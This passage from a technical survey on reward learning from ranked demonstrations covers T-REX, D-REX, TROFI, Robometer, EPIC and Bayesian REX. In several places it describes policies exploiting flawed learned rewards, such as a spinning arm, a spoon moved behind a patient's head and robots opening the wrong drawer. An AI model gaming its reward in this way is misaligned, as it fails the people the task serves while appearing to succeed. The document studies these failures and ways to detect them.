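With correct rankings, T-REX beat the best of the 12 demonstrations in seven of the eight Atari games. It scored 3,336 on Beam Rider, a shooting game, where the best demonstration scored 1,332, and 221 on Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32. It still lost at Pong, but by less than the best demonstration did. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0. Each T-REX score is an average over 30 games, taken from the best of three training runs. Brown and colleagues picked that run by its true score, so a user without access to the true score should expect worse results.

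Behavioural cloning from observation, an imitation method that guesses the demonstrator's actions from the video and copies them, did much worse with the same demonstrations. It scored below the average demonstration in all eight games. T-REX compares less favourably with the earlier Atari method that used 3,400 preferences and far better demonstrations. Of the seven games both methods were tested on, T-REX scored higher on three and lower on four, including Hero, where the older method reached 35,000.

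All of these demonstrations came from partly trained agents. Brown and colleagues also tried 12 recordings of novice human players for each of five games, ranked by their true scores.

| Game | Best human demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

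The failures resemble Hero in that all three games require the player to find a way through a maze while balancing several goals, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. *SPLASH!* (2025), which builds on D-REX, also names Hero and Montezuma's Revenge as long games for which T-REX struggles to learn a good reward. One likely reason is that the reward depends on only four frames at a time. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the value of standing in front of a door depends on whether the player picked up a key some time ago.

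On the robots, policies trained on the learned reward outperformed the demonstrations while moving in a similar style. The weakest demonstrations for HalfCheetah showed the robot crawling, and the T-REX policy also crawled, but faster. It covered a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best of those demonstrations and 199 for an agent trained on the true reward. On the better of the two demonstration sets for Ant, however, T-REX failed, covering 7.3 compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

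### Extrapolation plots

Brown and colleagues used a graph to check whether a learned reward extrapolates beyond the demonstrations. Each point is one run, with its true return on the horizontal axis and its predicted return, rescaled to the range of the true returns, on the vertical axis. Some points are demonstrations, and others are runs the network was not trained on, many of them much better than any demonstration. If the new points continue upward in line with the demonstrations, the reward extrapolates well. If they level off or scatter, the network can rank the runs it was trained on but not better ones.

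The plots showed accurate extrapolation for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in all five. The correlation was weaker for Ant, Pong, Q*bert and Hero.

Brown and colleagues attribute the Pong reward's bias toward long, undecided games to overfitting to poor demonstrations. The best demonstration lost by six points and the average one by almost sixteen, so every demonstration was a loss. Among losing players, the better ones hold out longer. A reward for long rallies would therefore fit the ranking well, and the rule about clip start times may have reinforced this bias. An agent trained on this reward learns to avoid losing but isn't rewarded for winning.

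Q*bert is the opposite case. Its learned reward extrapolated poorly, but T-REX scored about 40 times as much as the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues found that the policy repeatedly lured Coily, a snake that chases the player, into jumping off the edge of the board, which earns points every time. None of the demonstrations showed this. The agent presumably found behaviour that the learned reward happened to favour and that also happened to score well. A high score therefore doesn't show that the reward was right, and the same reward could have led to a useless policy if the agent had happened to find different behaviour.

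A good plot is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the unseen runs came from agents trained on the true score and so show competent play. An agent trained on the learned reward may reach places that competent players never do, and the plot has no points there.

### The condition for beating the demonstrator

The D-REX paper states its guarantee of beating the demonstrator as an inequality. Suppose that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s), and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The true reward is the learned reward plus an error ε(s), which can differ from state to state. Brown and colleagues prove that the learner's policy has a higher value than the demonstrations if

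$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) \;>\; \max_k \left|\Phi_k(\pi^*) - \Phi_k(\hat\pi)\right| + \frac{2\max_s|\epsilon(s)|}{1-\gamma}$$

The terms are as follows:

- J(π*) is the value of the best possible policy under the true reward.
- J(D) is the average true return of the demonstrations, so the left side is the demonstrator's shortfall.
- Φₖ(π*) and Φₖ(π̂) are the discounted counts of feature k under the best policy and under the learner's policy. The formula takes the feature with the largest gap.
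- max|ε(s)| is the largest error of the learned reward in any state.
- γ is the discount factor.

The proof shows that the right side is an upper bound on the learner's shortfall. Part of that shortfall comes from the learner encountering features more or less often than the best policy does. Because the weights add up to at most 1, this part cannot exceed the largest gap in feature counts. The rest comes from reward errors. An error of max|ε| at every step adds up to max|ε|(1 + γ + γ² + …) = max|ε|/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the learned reward undervalues the best policy by this amount and overvalues the learner's by the same amount, hence the factor of 2. If the demonstrator's shortfall exceeds the bound, it must also exceed the learner's.

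With γ = 0.99 and a largest reward error of 0.01, the error term is 2. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, a feature that is always fully present has a discounted count of 100, and values under the learned reward lie between −100 and 100, so an error term of 2 is modest. But if one feature is present in 60% of the best policy's steps and 50% of the learner's, after discounting, its counts are 60 and 50, a gap of 10. The guarantee then applies only if the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by more than 12. If the largest reward error were 0.1, the shortfall would have to exceed 30.

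The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so T-REX can beat a demonstrator without meeting it. The bound depends on the state where the learned reward is least accurate, even if neither policy ever visits that state, so a reward that is accurate almost everywhere can still fail the condition. Meeting the condition guarantees only that the policy beats the average demonstration, not the best one. Nobody can check the condition in practice because both sides depend on the true reward. It is mainly useful for showing that an accurate reward and a policy that behaves much like the best one both matter.

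Doing better than the demonstrator is also a weaker achievement than finding the right reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that the theory behind T-REX and D-REX guarantees only the former. They construct sets of demonstrations for which every reward estimated from rankings scores the truly optimal policy below some other policy by at least a fixed amount. On the same demonstrations, their own method can get arbitrarily close to the right answer. It requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and keeps all the rewards that are consistent with every limit. This also works for two demonstrators who are equally good at different parts of a task, whom a strict ranking can't order. However, someone has to supply the limits, which is harder than saying which run was better.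 The examples were also built for a proof, so they don't show how often rankings give a wrong reward in practice.

### Learning from an archive

T-REX holds the learned reward fixed while the agent explores. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises T-REX and D-REX for this because the agent can reach states missing from the demonstrations, where the reward is a guess. One remedy is offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed archive of recorded play without letting the agent explore, but it usually needs a reward for every recorded step.

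*TROFI*, from the games company Electronic Arts, gets these rewards from T-REX and then trains the policy with an existing algorithm called TD3+BC. The algorithm learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward after taking action a in state s, and then looks for the policy π that maximises the average of

$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2$$

over the archive, where a is the action that the recording shows and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The second part penalises the policy for straying from the recorded actions, and so for wandering into situations that the ranking never covered.

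TROFI averaged a normalised score of 81 on twelve simulated robot archives and one 3D game. The same algorithm scored 79 with the true reward and 36 with a constant reward, while behavioural cloning, a separate method that uses no reward, scored 47. Ranking only 5% of the runs, which for one Hopper archive meant ten runs, usually lowered the score only slightly. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the rankings came from the true returns, not from people, and the averages use whichever number of ranked runs worked best in preliminary tests. The 3D game is closest to the intended use, but it hardly tested the reward, since TROFI scored 34.5, the true reward 34.4 and a constant reward 33.1.

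On one HalfCheetah archive, TROFI scored 55 with its learned reward, against 48 with the true reward, even though the true reward defines the score. *TROFI* attributes this to the learned reward being easier for the algorithm to use. The estimate Q had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual discounted rewards when the algorithm used the learned reward, but only 0.14 when it used the true reward. Rescaling the true reward to look more like the learned one also raised the score, so the advantage came from the form of the numbers and not from better knowledge of the task.

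T-REX has uses outside games and robots. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses the T-REX loss to learn a reward for AI agents in businesses, but its network scores actions as well as states.

### Robot reward models trained on comparisons

T-REX learns a new reward from scratch for every task. Recent work on robots trains one large model on many tasks and describes each task to it in words. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 4-billion-parameter model that already handles images and text, and trains it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. Given a video and an instruction, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed at each frame and whether it is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better.

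The comparisons need no human labels. Some pair a successful run with a failed run of the same task. Others pair a video of the right task with one of a different task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. Failed runs are valuable in these comparisons because it is hard to say how much progress they had made at each moment, but obvious that a successful run is better. Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

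Unlike T-REX, which compares summed rewards, Robometer compares two videos using a separate output. Its reward comes from the progress estimate, which the model learns mostly from successful runs by assuming that progress rises evenly with time. The comparisons affect the reward only indirectly, by changing the internal features that both outputs share.

The comparisons still helped a great deal. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested how well the final rewards ranked failed, mediocre and successful runs in scenes that the model had not been trained on. With progress labels alone, the rank correlation was 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed runs raised it to 0.64. A more common test, which checks whether the reward rises during a successful video, did not detect this improvement, with scores of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94 for the same three versions. On a real robot arm, reinforcement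 learning with Robometer's reward raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes. A rival model, RoboReward, reached 55%, partly because it often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object.

Torne and colleagues stay closer to T-REX. They apply the Bradley-Terry loss to scores summed over whole trajectories, but ask people to compare two runs separately on qualities those people choose, such as speed or carefulness. A faster but rougher run can then be preferred for speed and not for carefulness, so people don't have to give a single verdict. The score at each step depends on everything the robot has done so far, so the reward can reflect events too early to appear in the four frames T-REX uses. On four real and two simulated tasks, the method did 38 percentage points better than alternatives that used success labels or a single overall preference. Torne and colleagues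 also keep the scores for different qualities separate when training the policy, because they expect a single combined reward to be easier to hack.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), by Guoqiang Liang, Lin and colleagues, is the broadest test of such models so far. They ran 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots and marked the moments when the task moved forward or backward. Robometer's final scores were useful for sorting whole runs. The highest-scoring tenth contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth.

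Robometer's step-by-step rewards were much less reliable. It detected only 26% of the moments when progress on the task reversed, and only 18% of the setbacks it flagged were real. Liang, Lin and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, on the same videos. When it was given the frames in order, 74% of the setbacks it flagged were real, but it detected only 24% of all actual setbacks. Putting an object in the wrong place was especially hard to detect, because it looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction.

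These errors are tolerable when the reward is used only to pick out the best recordings, but they are more of a problem when it is used to train an agent. The agent collects the reward at every step, so it can increase its total by finding places where the reward is too high. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training a policy against a fixed learned reward increased both the number of successes and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

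## Checking the learned reward before trusting it

The usual way to check a learned reward is to hold some ranked pairs out of training and count how many the reward orders correctly. A reward can pass this test almost perfectly and still produce a useless policy. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

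Tien and colleagues made the learning problem easy. They took a policy trained on the true reward, added different amounts of noise to it, as D-REX does, and recorded 324 runs. A program compared every pair of runs by true return, which gave 52,326 error-free preferences. The reward network's inputs included every feature needed to work out the true reward. They tested the network on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

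| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

More data made a large difference only in Feeding, where 780 preferences had led to a success rate of 6%. Tien and colleagues call it reward misidentification when a learned reward has a low test error but a policy that optimises it does badly under the true reward. A common cause is causal confusion, where the learned reward depends on features that accompany good behaviour without making it good.

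### A spoon behind the patient's head

In Feeding, the true reward includes a penalty for the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In most of the recorded runs, the spoon approaches from in front of the face. Let d be the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, in centimetres, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. In simplified form, the true penalty is −|d|, but the network learned something closer to d. Both are −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, but when it is 10 cm behind, the true value is still −10 and the learned value is +10. The robot therefore earns more learned reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head than by feeding the patient.

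The test runs came from the same kind of noisy policy as the training runs, so few if any contained the behaviour that would have exposed the error.

The Reacher policy folds its arm and spins. In the recordings, states with high angular velocity had slightly higher true rewards, and the network learned a small positive weight on velocity. That weight hardly matters at ordinary speeds, but a fast enough spin makes it outweigh everything else. On the test pairs, the same network correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below runs that reached the target. (T-REX's reward for long, undecided games of Pong was a similar mistake.)

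### What makes the confusion worse

Tien and colleagues separately varied several conditions, including the number of distractor features. These are inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as Reacher's joint angles and angular velocities. Removing them all greatly improved the Reacher policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward depends on.

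A small amount of label noise made the policies much worse than perfect labels did, without lowering test accuracy. The noisy labels came from a simulated person whose choices were sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, which mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs. Adding more of these preferences seemed to make the policies worse still. T-REX tolerated noise on Hopper with about 15% of pairs misordered, so the tolerance must depend heavily on the task.

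Hiding relevant features from the reward network was also very damaging. In a separate comparison on Feeding, success fell from 97% to 4% when the network could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same restricted view, so the robot could do the task without the missing information, although the reward network needed it to judge the task.

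Larger reward networks did not reliably help. In Feeding, with the largest dataset, performance rose steadily with network size. In Reacher, it rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network.

None of these remedies worked on Itch Scratching. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target at a new point without pressing too hard. The network's inputs were enough to determine this, but it apparently failed to combine them. When Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred, performance rose sharply.

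HalfCheetah was the exception, as its learned reward roughly agreed with the true one when trained on 7,140 or more preferences. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs. T-REX's successes on running robots came from similarly simple tasks, so they provide little evidence about how rankings would work for feeding a patient.

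### Why held-out accuracy gives no warning

Accuracy on held-out pairs measures how well a learned reward ranks behaviour similar to the demonstrations. But training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour has the highest learned reward, which is often very different from anything in the ranked demonstrations.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured this for robots that use a learned reward to plan. At each step, the planner simulates 256 short action sequences, all of them noisy variations on the plan of a cloned policy. It averages them, giving more weight to those with higher learned returns, and executes the first action of the result. For mild search with one weighting rule, they prove that the expected gain in true return from this weighting is

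$$\rho \,\sigma\, s$$

where s measures how unequal the weights are, σ is the spread of true returns across the sequences, and ρ is the correlation between learned and true returns across the same sequences. Searching harder increases s, which helps if ρ is positive and does harm if it is negative. Held-out accuracy does not appear in the formula, and it turned out to be a poor guide to ρ. A reward for opening a drawer, fitted to 500 synthetic labels, had a held-out accuracy of 88% but a ρ of only 0.07. If the returns follow a normal distribution, this means that it ordered about 52% of the planner's own options correctly, little better than a coin toss.

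In Bakshi and Bose's study, the most accurate reward gave the worst results. One of them compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing the true returns, and the reward fitted to these labels reached 97% accuracy. With hard search on this reward, the robot opened the drawer in none of 20 runs, although the cloned policy alone opened it in all 10. The main problem was 55 pairs that the labeller had marked "can't tell". When all 300 pairs were ordered by true return, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When those 55 pairs were removed and the rest were still in true order, it never did. A planner chooses between similar options, so it needs the close comparisons that people find hardest.

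### Checks beyond accuracy

A simple check is to compare the learned return of the policy trained on the learned reward with that of a policy known to be good. In Feeding, the trained policy did badly, yet its learned return was 277, against 124 for the good policy. The order was the same in Reacher and Itch Scratching. The reward was at fault in these cases, because training had found a policy with a high learned return. On HalfCheetah with the most data, the trained policy also did badly, but its learned return was only 191, against 816 for the good policy, so the reward was roughly right and the reinforcement learning had failed.

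This check requires a good policy, or at least good recordings. It is also ambiguous when the aim is to outperform the demonstrator. A successful policy should then have a higher learned return than the demonstrations, so someone has to watch what the policy does to tell whether it has succeeded.

A saliency map can show why a learned reward is wrong. Tien and colleagues computed the gradient of the reward with respect to each input at every step of a run. This gradient measures how the reward would change if that input rose slightly. In Feeding, the gradient for the spoon's position stayed positive when the spoon was behind the head, where it should have turned negative. In Reacher, the gradient for velocity was small and would have been easy to overlook. It stood out only when compared with a second map of how widely each feature varied during the run. Reading these maps requires knowing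 what the gradients should look like, which is much harder when the inputs are pixels.

Distribution shift is easier to measure because doing so requires no knowledge of the task. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish states and actions in the ranked runs from those of the new policy, and used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In Feeding, the estimate was 4.7 when the reward network could observe the food and 45.7 when it could not. A large shift means the ranked runs are weak evidence about the new policy, but the policy may still be good. In Bakshi and Bose's window-opening task, the robot spent most of its time outside the labelled data, and searching harder still helped. When Tien and colleagues subtracted the estimated shift from the reward during training, performance got worse, apparently because the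 agent learned to exploit the classifier as well.

If the true reward is available, as it is in a benchmark, the two reward functions can be compared directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance for this called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). Two rewards can look very different and still have the same best policies. One may be a multiple of the other, or it may include potential shaping, an extra term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that pays the agent for entering a promising state s′ and charges it for leaving. EPIC first removes any shaping. Let m(x) be the average reward for leaving state x with a random action and a random next state, and let m̄ be the average of m over random states. EPIC replaces each reward R with

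$$\tilde R(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Adding a shaping term to R changes the last three terms by exactly the opposite amount, so the two cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that when it is small, the best policy for the learned reward can lose only a limited amount of true return, provided the chosen transitions cover those the policies produce.

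The measured distance between a learned reward and the true reward depends on which transitions are used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward in a maze except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random play and almost zero on an expert's, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30, while one trained on the true reward scored −5. Tien and colleagues found the same problem in learned rewards. On the states used for reward learning, a large network was slightly closer to the true reward than a small one (0.21 against 0.23). On the states that policy training reached, the large network's distance was 0.71, which means it had no correlation with the true reward. The small network's distance was 0.60.

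EPIC can compare learned rewards with one another even when the true reward is unknown. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct, but this similarity is weak evidence if all the rewards were learned from the same labels. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among five reward networks trained on the same labels understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8, because the networks shared their mistakes.

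The last check is to freeze the reward and train a new policy from scratch. T-REX does this anyway, but many methods train the reward and the policy together, collecting new preferences as the policy improves. Such a policy may behave well only because the reward corrected it at each stage. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) tested this on HalfCheetah. When the original policy was trained longer between rounds of preferences, it improved, but new policies trained on the final reward did worse. The paper suggests that the preferences then came almost entirely from good runs, so the reward gave little guidance to an untrained policy.

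In a simple task with two rooms, some new policies earned almost nothing when trained on a single reward network. When trained on the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. McKinney and colleagues warn that averaging may not work on larger tasks.

Retraining still needs the true reward or a person to judge the new policy, and even a good result applies only to the conditions of the test. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice, instead of B.

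### Whether people judge by summed reward

Fitting a reward with the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people compare runs by their summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

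$$V^*(\text{start}) - \left(\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\right)$$

where V* is the value of a state if the agent acts perfectly from then on. Suppose that each step costs 1 point and the agent starts five steps from its goal. Two steps towards the goal have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and two steps away have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The summed reward is −2 either way, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent.

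In a grid world, the regret model predicted people's preferences better than summed reward did, and it led to better policies. But it also makes the questionable assumptions that people can recognise the best decisions, which is difficult outside their expertise, and that they prefer a sound decision to a lucky one, such as buying a winning lottery ticket.

If people do judge by regret, the usual method learns the optimal advantage instead of a reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that treating this advantage as a reward is often harmless. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero and all others are negative, so the agent will still choose the best actions. But small errors can make the estimates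 along some loop of states add up to more than zero, and the agent may then prefer to go round the loop forever.

The objection is also weaker for whole runs than for clips. If two runs start in the same state, both reach an end and actions have predictable results, the regret and summed-reward models make identical predictions. These conditions fit a ranking of complete Atari games reasonably well. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives more practical reasons to keep using summed reward. It makes learning simpler, and much existing research builds on it. Regret also can't explain the failures that Tien and colleagues found, because their labels came from a program that summed the true reward.

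### What now reduces confusion

One remedy is to ask people for the reasons behind their preferences. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained rewards for a robot that must handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for the picking task, the larger cube was always red, so the preferences could not show whether size or colour mattered. Each preference therefore came with the reason "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the network's internal space, and training forces the part of the reward along that direction to account for the preference. In the stricter of two versions, the rest of the reward must be equal for the two runs being compared.

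When Hwang and colleagues swapped the colours, this version ordered 82% of picking pairs correctly, compared with 60% for a network trained on the same tasks without reasons. With reasons for only a quarter of the preferences, it still ordered 78% correctly. However, the experiments were all simulated, and programs supplied both the preferences and the reasons. A person who misunderstands their own preference could steer the reward in the wrong direction.

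Another approach is to choose comparisons that separate competing explanations. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid tasks with misleading cues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that becomes still whenever the agent stops, including at the goal. Their method picks the run whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward network, and places it in a complete ranking. On a task with lava to avoid, the average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. This result is suggestive at best, because each method had only five training runs and there was little label noise.

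Labelling the planner's own behaviour was the most effective remedy in Bakshi and Bose's experiments. With 500 synthetic labels from the original data, hard search opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs. When half of the labels came from the planner's runs instead, hard search opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, and the average true return rose from 504 to 834. Tien and colleagues tried a similar idea, adding comparisons with ten new runs in each of 50 rounds, but the policies remained poor. The approach may have worked for the planner because the planner stays close to a cloned policy, so a few hundred labels can cover much of what it does.

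Bakshi and Bose also tested the reward on 100 pairs of the planner's own options and used the result to limit how hard the planner could search. The drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs when the person who had labelled the training data judged these pairs, and in all 10 when the other author judged them. The first person's judgements could not reveal mistakes that the reward had learned from that person's labels.

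In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed a check to run before any training. They used Robometer as the reward for a robot that had to open the middle drawer of three. Training raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, but it also raised the share of runs in which the robot opened the wrong drawer and failed the task from 14% to 25%, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

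The explanation lies in how Robometer scored the original policy's runs. The average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, because most other failures achieved very little. If training also penalises the policy for moving away from its original behaviour, and β is the strength of that penalty, the probability p(c) of an outcome c initially changes at the rate

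$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

Training makes any outcome with an above-average reward more common, even if successes score higher. The check is therefore to run the original policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and see whether any kind of failure scores higher than the runs it could replace. Its predictions were correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. But the check can find only failures that the original policy produces and that someone has thought to label. It would probably have missed the spinning arm in Reacher.

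## Sampling the many reward functions that fit the rankings

T-REX uses only one of the many reward functions that fit the ranking equally well. In the shooting game, the ranking is consistent with a life being worth anything between three and nine aliens. If the fitted reward makes a life worth eight, the timid style of play that saves one life but shoots six fewer aliens gains 2 points. Across all the rewards that fit, the same change ranges from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 3. Shooting two more aliens at no cost in lives also gains 2 points under the fitted reward, but it is an improvement under every other reward that fits. Because the fitted reward gives both changes the same score, it can't show that only the second is an improvement under all of them.

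Bayesian methods keep the whole range by giving each possible reward a probability. If w is the list of reward weights, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid \text{rankings}) \propto P(\text{rankings} \mid w)\, P(w)$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior P(w) is the probability of the weights before anyone has ranked anything. The likelihood P(rankings | w) is the probability that a person with those weights would give these rankings. Their product, scaled to add up to 1, is the posterior. There is usually no simple formula for it, so the learner draws samples using MCMC, a random walk through the possible rewards that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

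### Bayesian IRL and its cost

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to ordinary demonstrations. They give a four-state task in which a high reward in any one of three states would explain the expert's behaviour. Their model, known as Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a demonstrator with reward R chooses action a in state s with probability

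$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

Here Q*_R(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting perfectly, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at very high β they are almost always the best. A mistake by the demonstrator makes the true reward less probable but doesn't rule it out.

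Ramachandran and Amir also proved that to get the highest average value across the posterior, a learner should train on the mean of the sampled rewards. This works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging the values gives the same result as averaging the rewards first. They recommend the mean over the MAP reward, the most probable one, because the posterior often has several peaks and the highest may not be typical. But the mean is still one reward function, so like T-REX's reward, it doesn't show how risky a policy is.

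The drawback is that computing Q* is slow. The learner has to solve the whole task to find the value of acting perfectly under a proposed reward, and the random walk proposes thousands of rewards. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the work by keeping the best policy for the current reward and updating it when the reward changes, but the algorithm is still slow. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) timed it on small grids in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Each effective sample (as much information as one independent draw) took 0.9 seconds on a grid of 9 squares, 9 seconds on 36 squares and 246 seconds on 144.

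Their own method, ValueWalk, proposes the Q-values instead and works out the reward from them:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

This needs no planning, and an effective sample on the 144-square grid took 0.8 seconds. Simple control tasks such as balancing a pole still took 2 to 19 hours.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) have since applied Bayesian IRL to Atari games in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, training a network to approximate the posterior instead of sampling from it. With 20 recordings of a trained expert, their method scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a leading method that learns only a single reward estimate. On small grids, its 90% intervals contained the true reward of a state 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier fast approximation. However, the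 simulated experts in that test followed the Boltzmann model, and the method still learns from near-optimal demonstrations, not from rankings of poor ones.

### A likelihood that needs no planning

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided the planning problem by using a different likelihood. Their method, Bayesian REX, takes the Bradley-Terry model from T-REX and multiplies the probabilities of all the ranked pairs:

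$$P(\text{rankings} \mid w) = \prod_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(\tau_j)}}$$

Φ(τ) is the feature counts of run τ, and β now measures how reliable the rankings are. Computing this takes only the returns of the recorded runs, so the learner doesn't have to play the game or find a policy. The ranking can also have gaps. Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* that if two runs are equally good, the learner can include the pair in both orders. Including both orders favours rewards that give the two runs similar returns.

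### Learning the features

The formula requires features, and Atari games provide only pixels. Bayesian REX therefore begins by training a network that compresses each stack of four frames into 64 numbers. The network learns from the 12 demonstrations by doing five tasks at once:

- **Ranking.** It predicts which of two clips comes from the better run, as in T-REX. This captures whatever distinguishes good play from bad.
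- **Inverse dynamics.** It predicts which action the player took between two consecutive states, which mainly requires tracking the player's own movement.
- **Forward dynamics.** It predicts the features of the next state from the current state and action, and repeats this for five steps. This captures short-term changes in the game.
- **Temporal distance.** It predicts how many steps separate two states in the same run, which captures long-term progress.
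- **Autoencoding.** It reconstructs the frames from the 64 numbers. This pushes the features to keep some information about everything on the screen.

The last four tasks are self-supervised: their answers come from the recordings themselves. Two of them use the player's actions, which T-REX doesn't need. For every task except autoencoding, the network has only one layer on top of the features, to encourage features that are useful in a weighted sum.

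### The random walk

After this training, Bayesian REX freezes the features. The reward is R(s) = w · φ(s), and only the 64 weights in w can change. The sampling then goes as follows:

1. Pass each demonstration through the network once, add up its features, and store the totals Φ(τ).
2. Start with random weights, scaled so that w has length 1.
3. Propose new weights by adding a small random number to each current weight and rescaling the result to length 1.
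4. Divide the posterior probability of the proposal by that of the current weights. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the proposal. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Record the current weights, whether or not they have changed, and return to step 3.

In the shooting game, suppose the current weights make a life worth five aliens and the proposal makes it worth two. Real proposals are much closer together. With weights of length 1 and β = 5, the ranking of the three runs has probability 0.86 under the current weights but only 0.10 under the proposal, which puts A and B in the wrong order. If the prior is the same for both, the walk moves to the proposal with probability 0.10/0.86, or about 11%. It therefore visits poorly fitting rewards occasionally but spends little time there.

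Freezing the features is what makes this fast. Suppose that there are m demonstrations of length T, that the learner wants N samples, and that one pass through the network costs |R|. If every proposal changed the whole network, the cost would grow as

$$O(mTN\,|R|)$$

With frozen features and k weights, it grows as

$$O(mT\,|R| + mkN)$$

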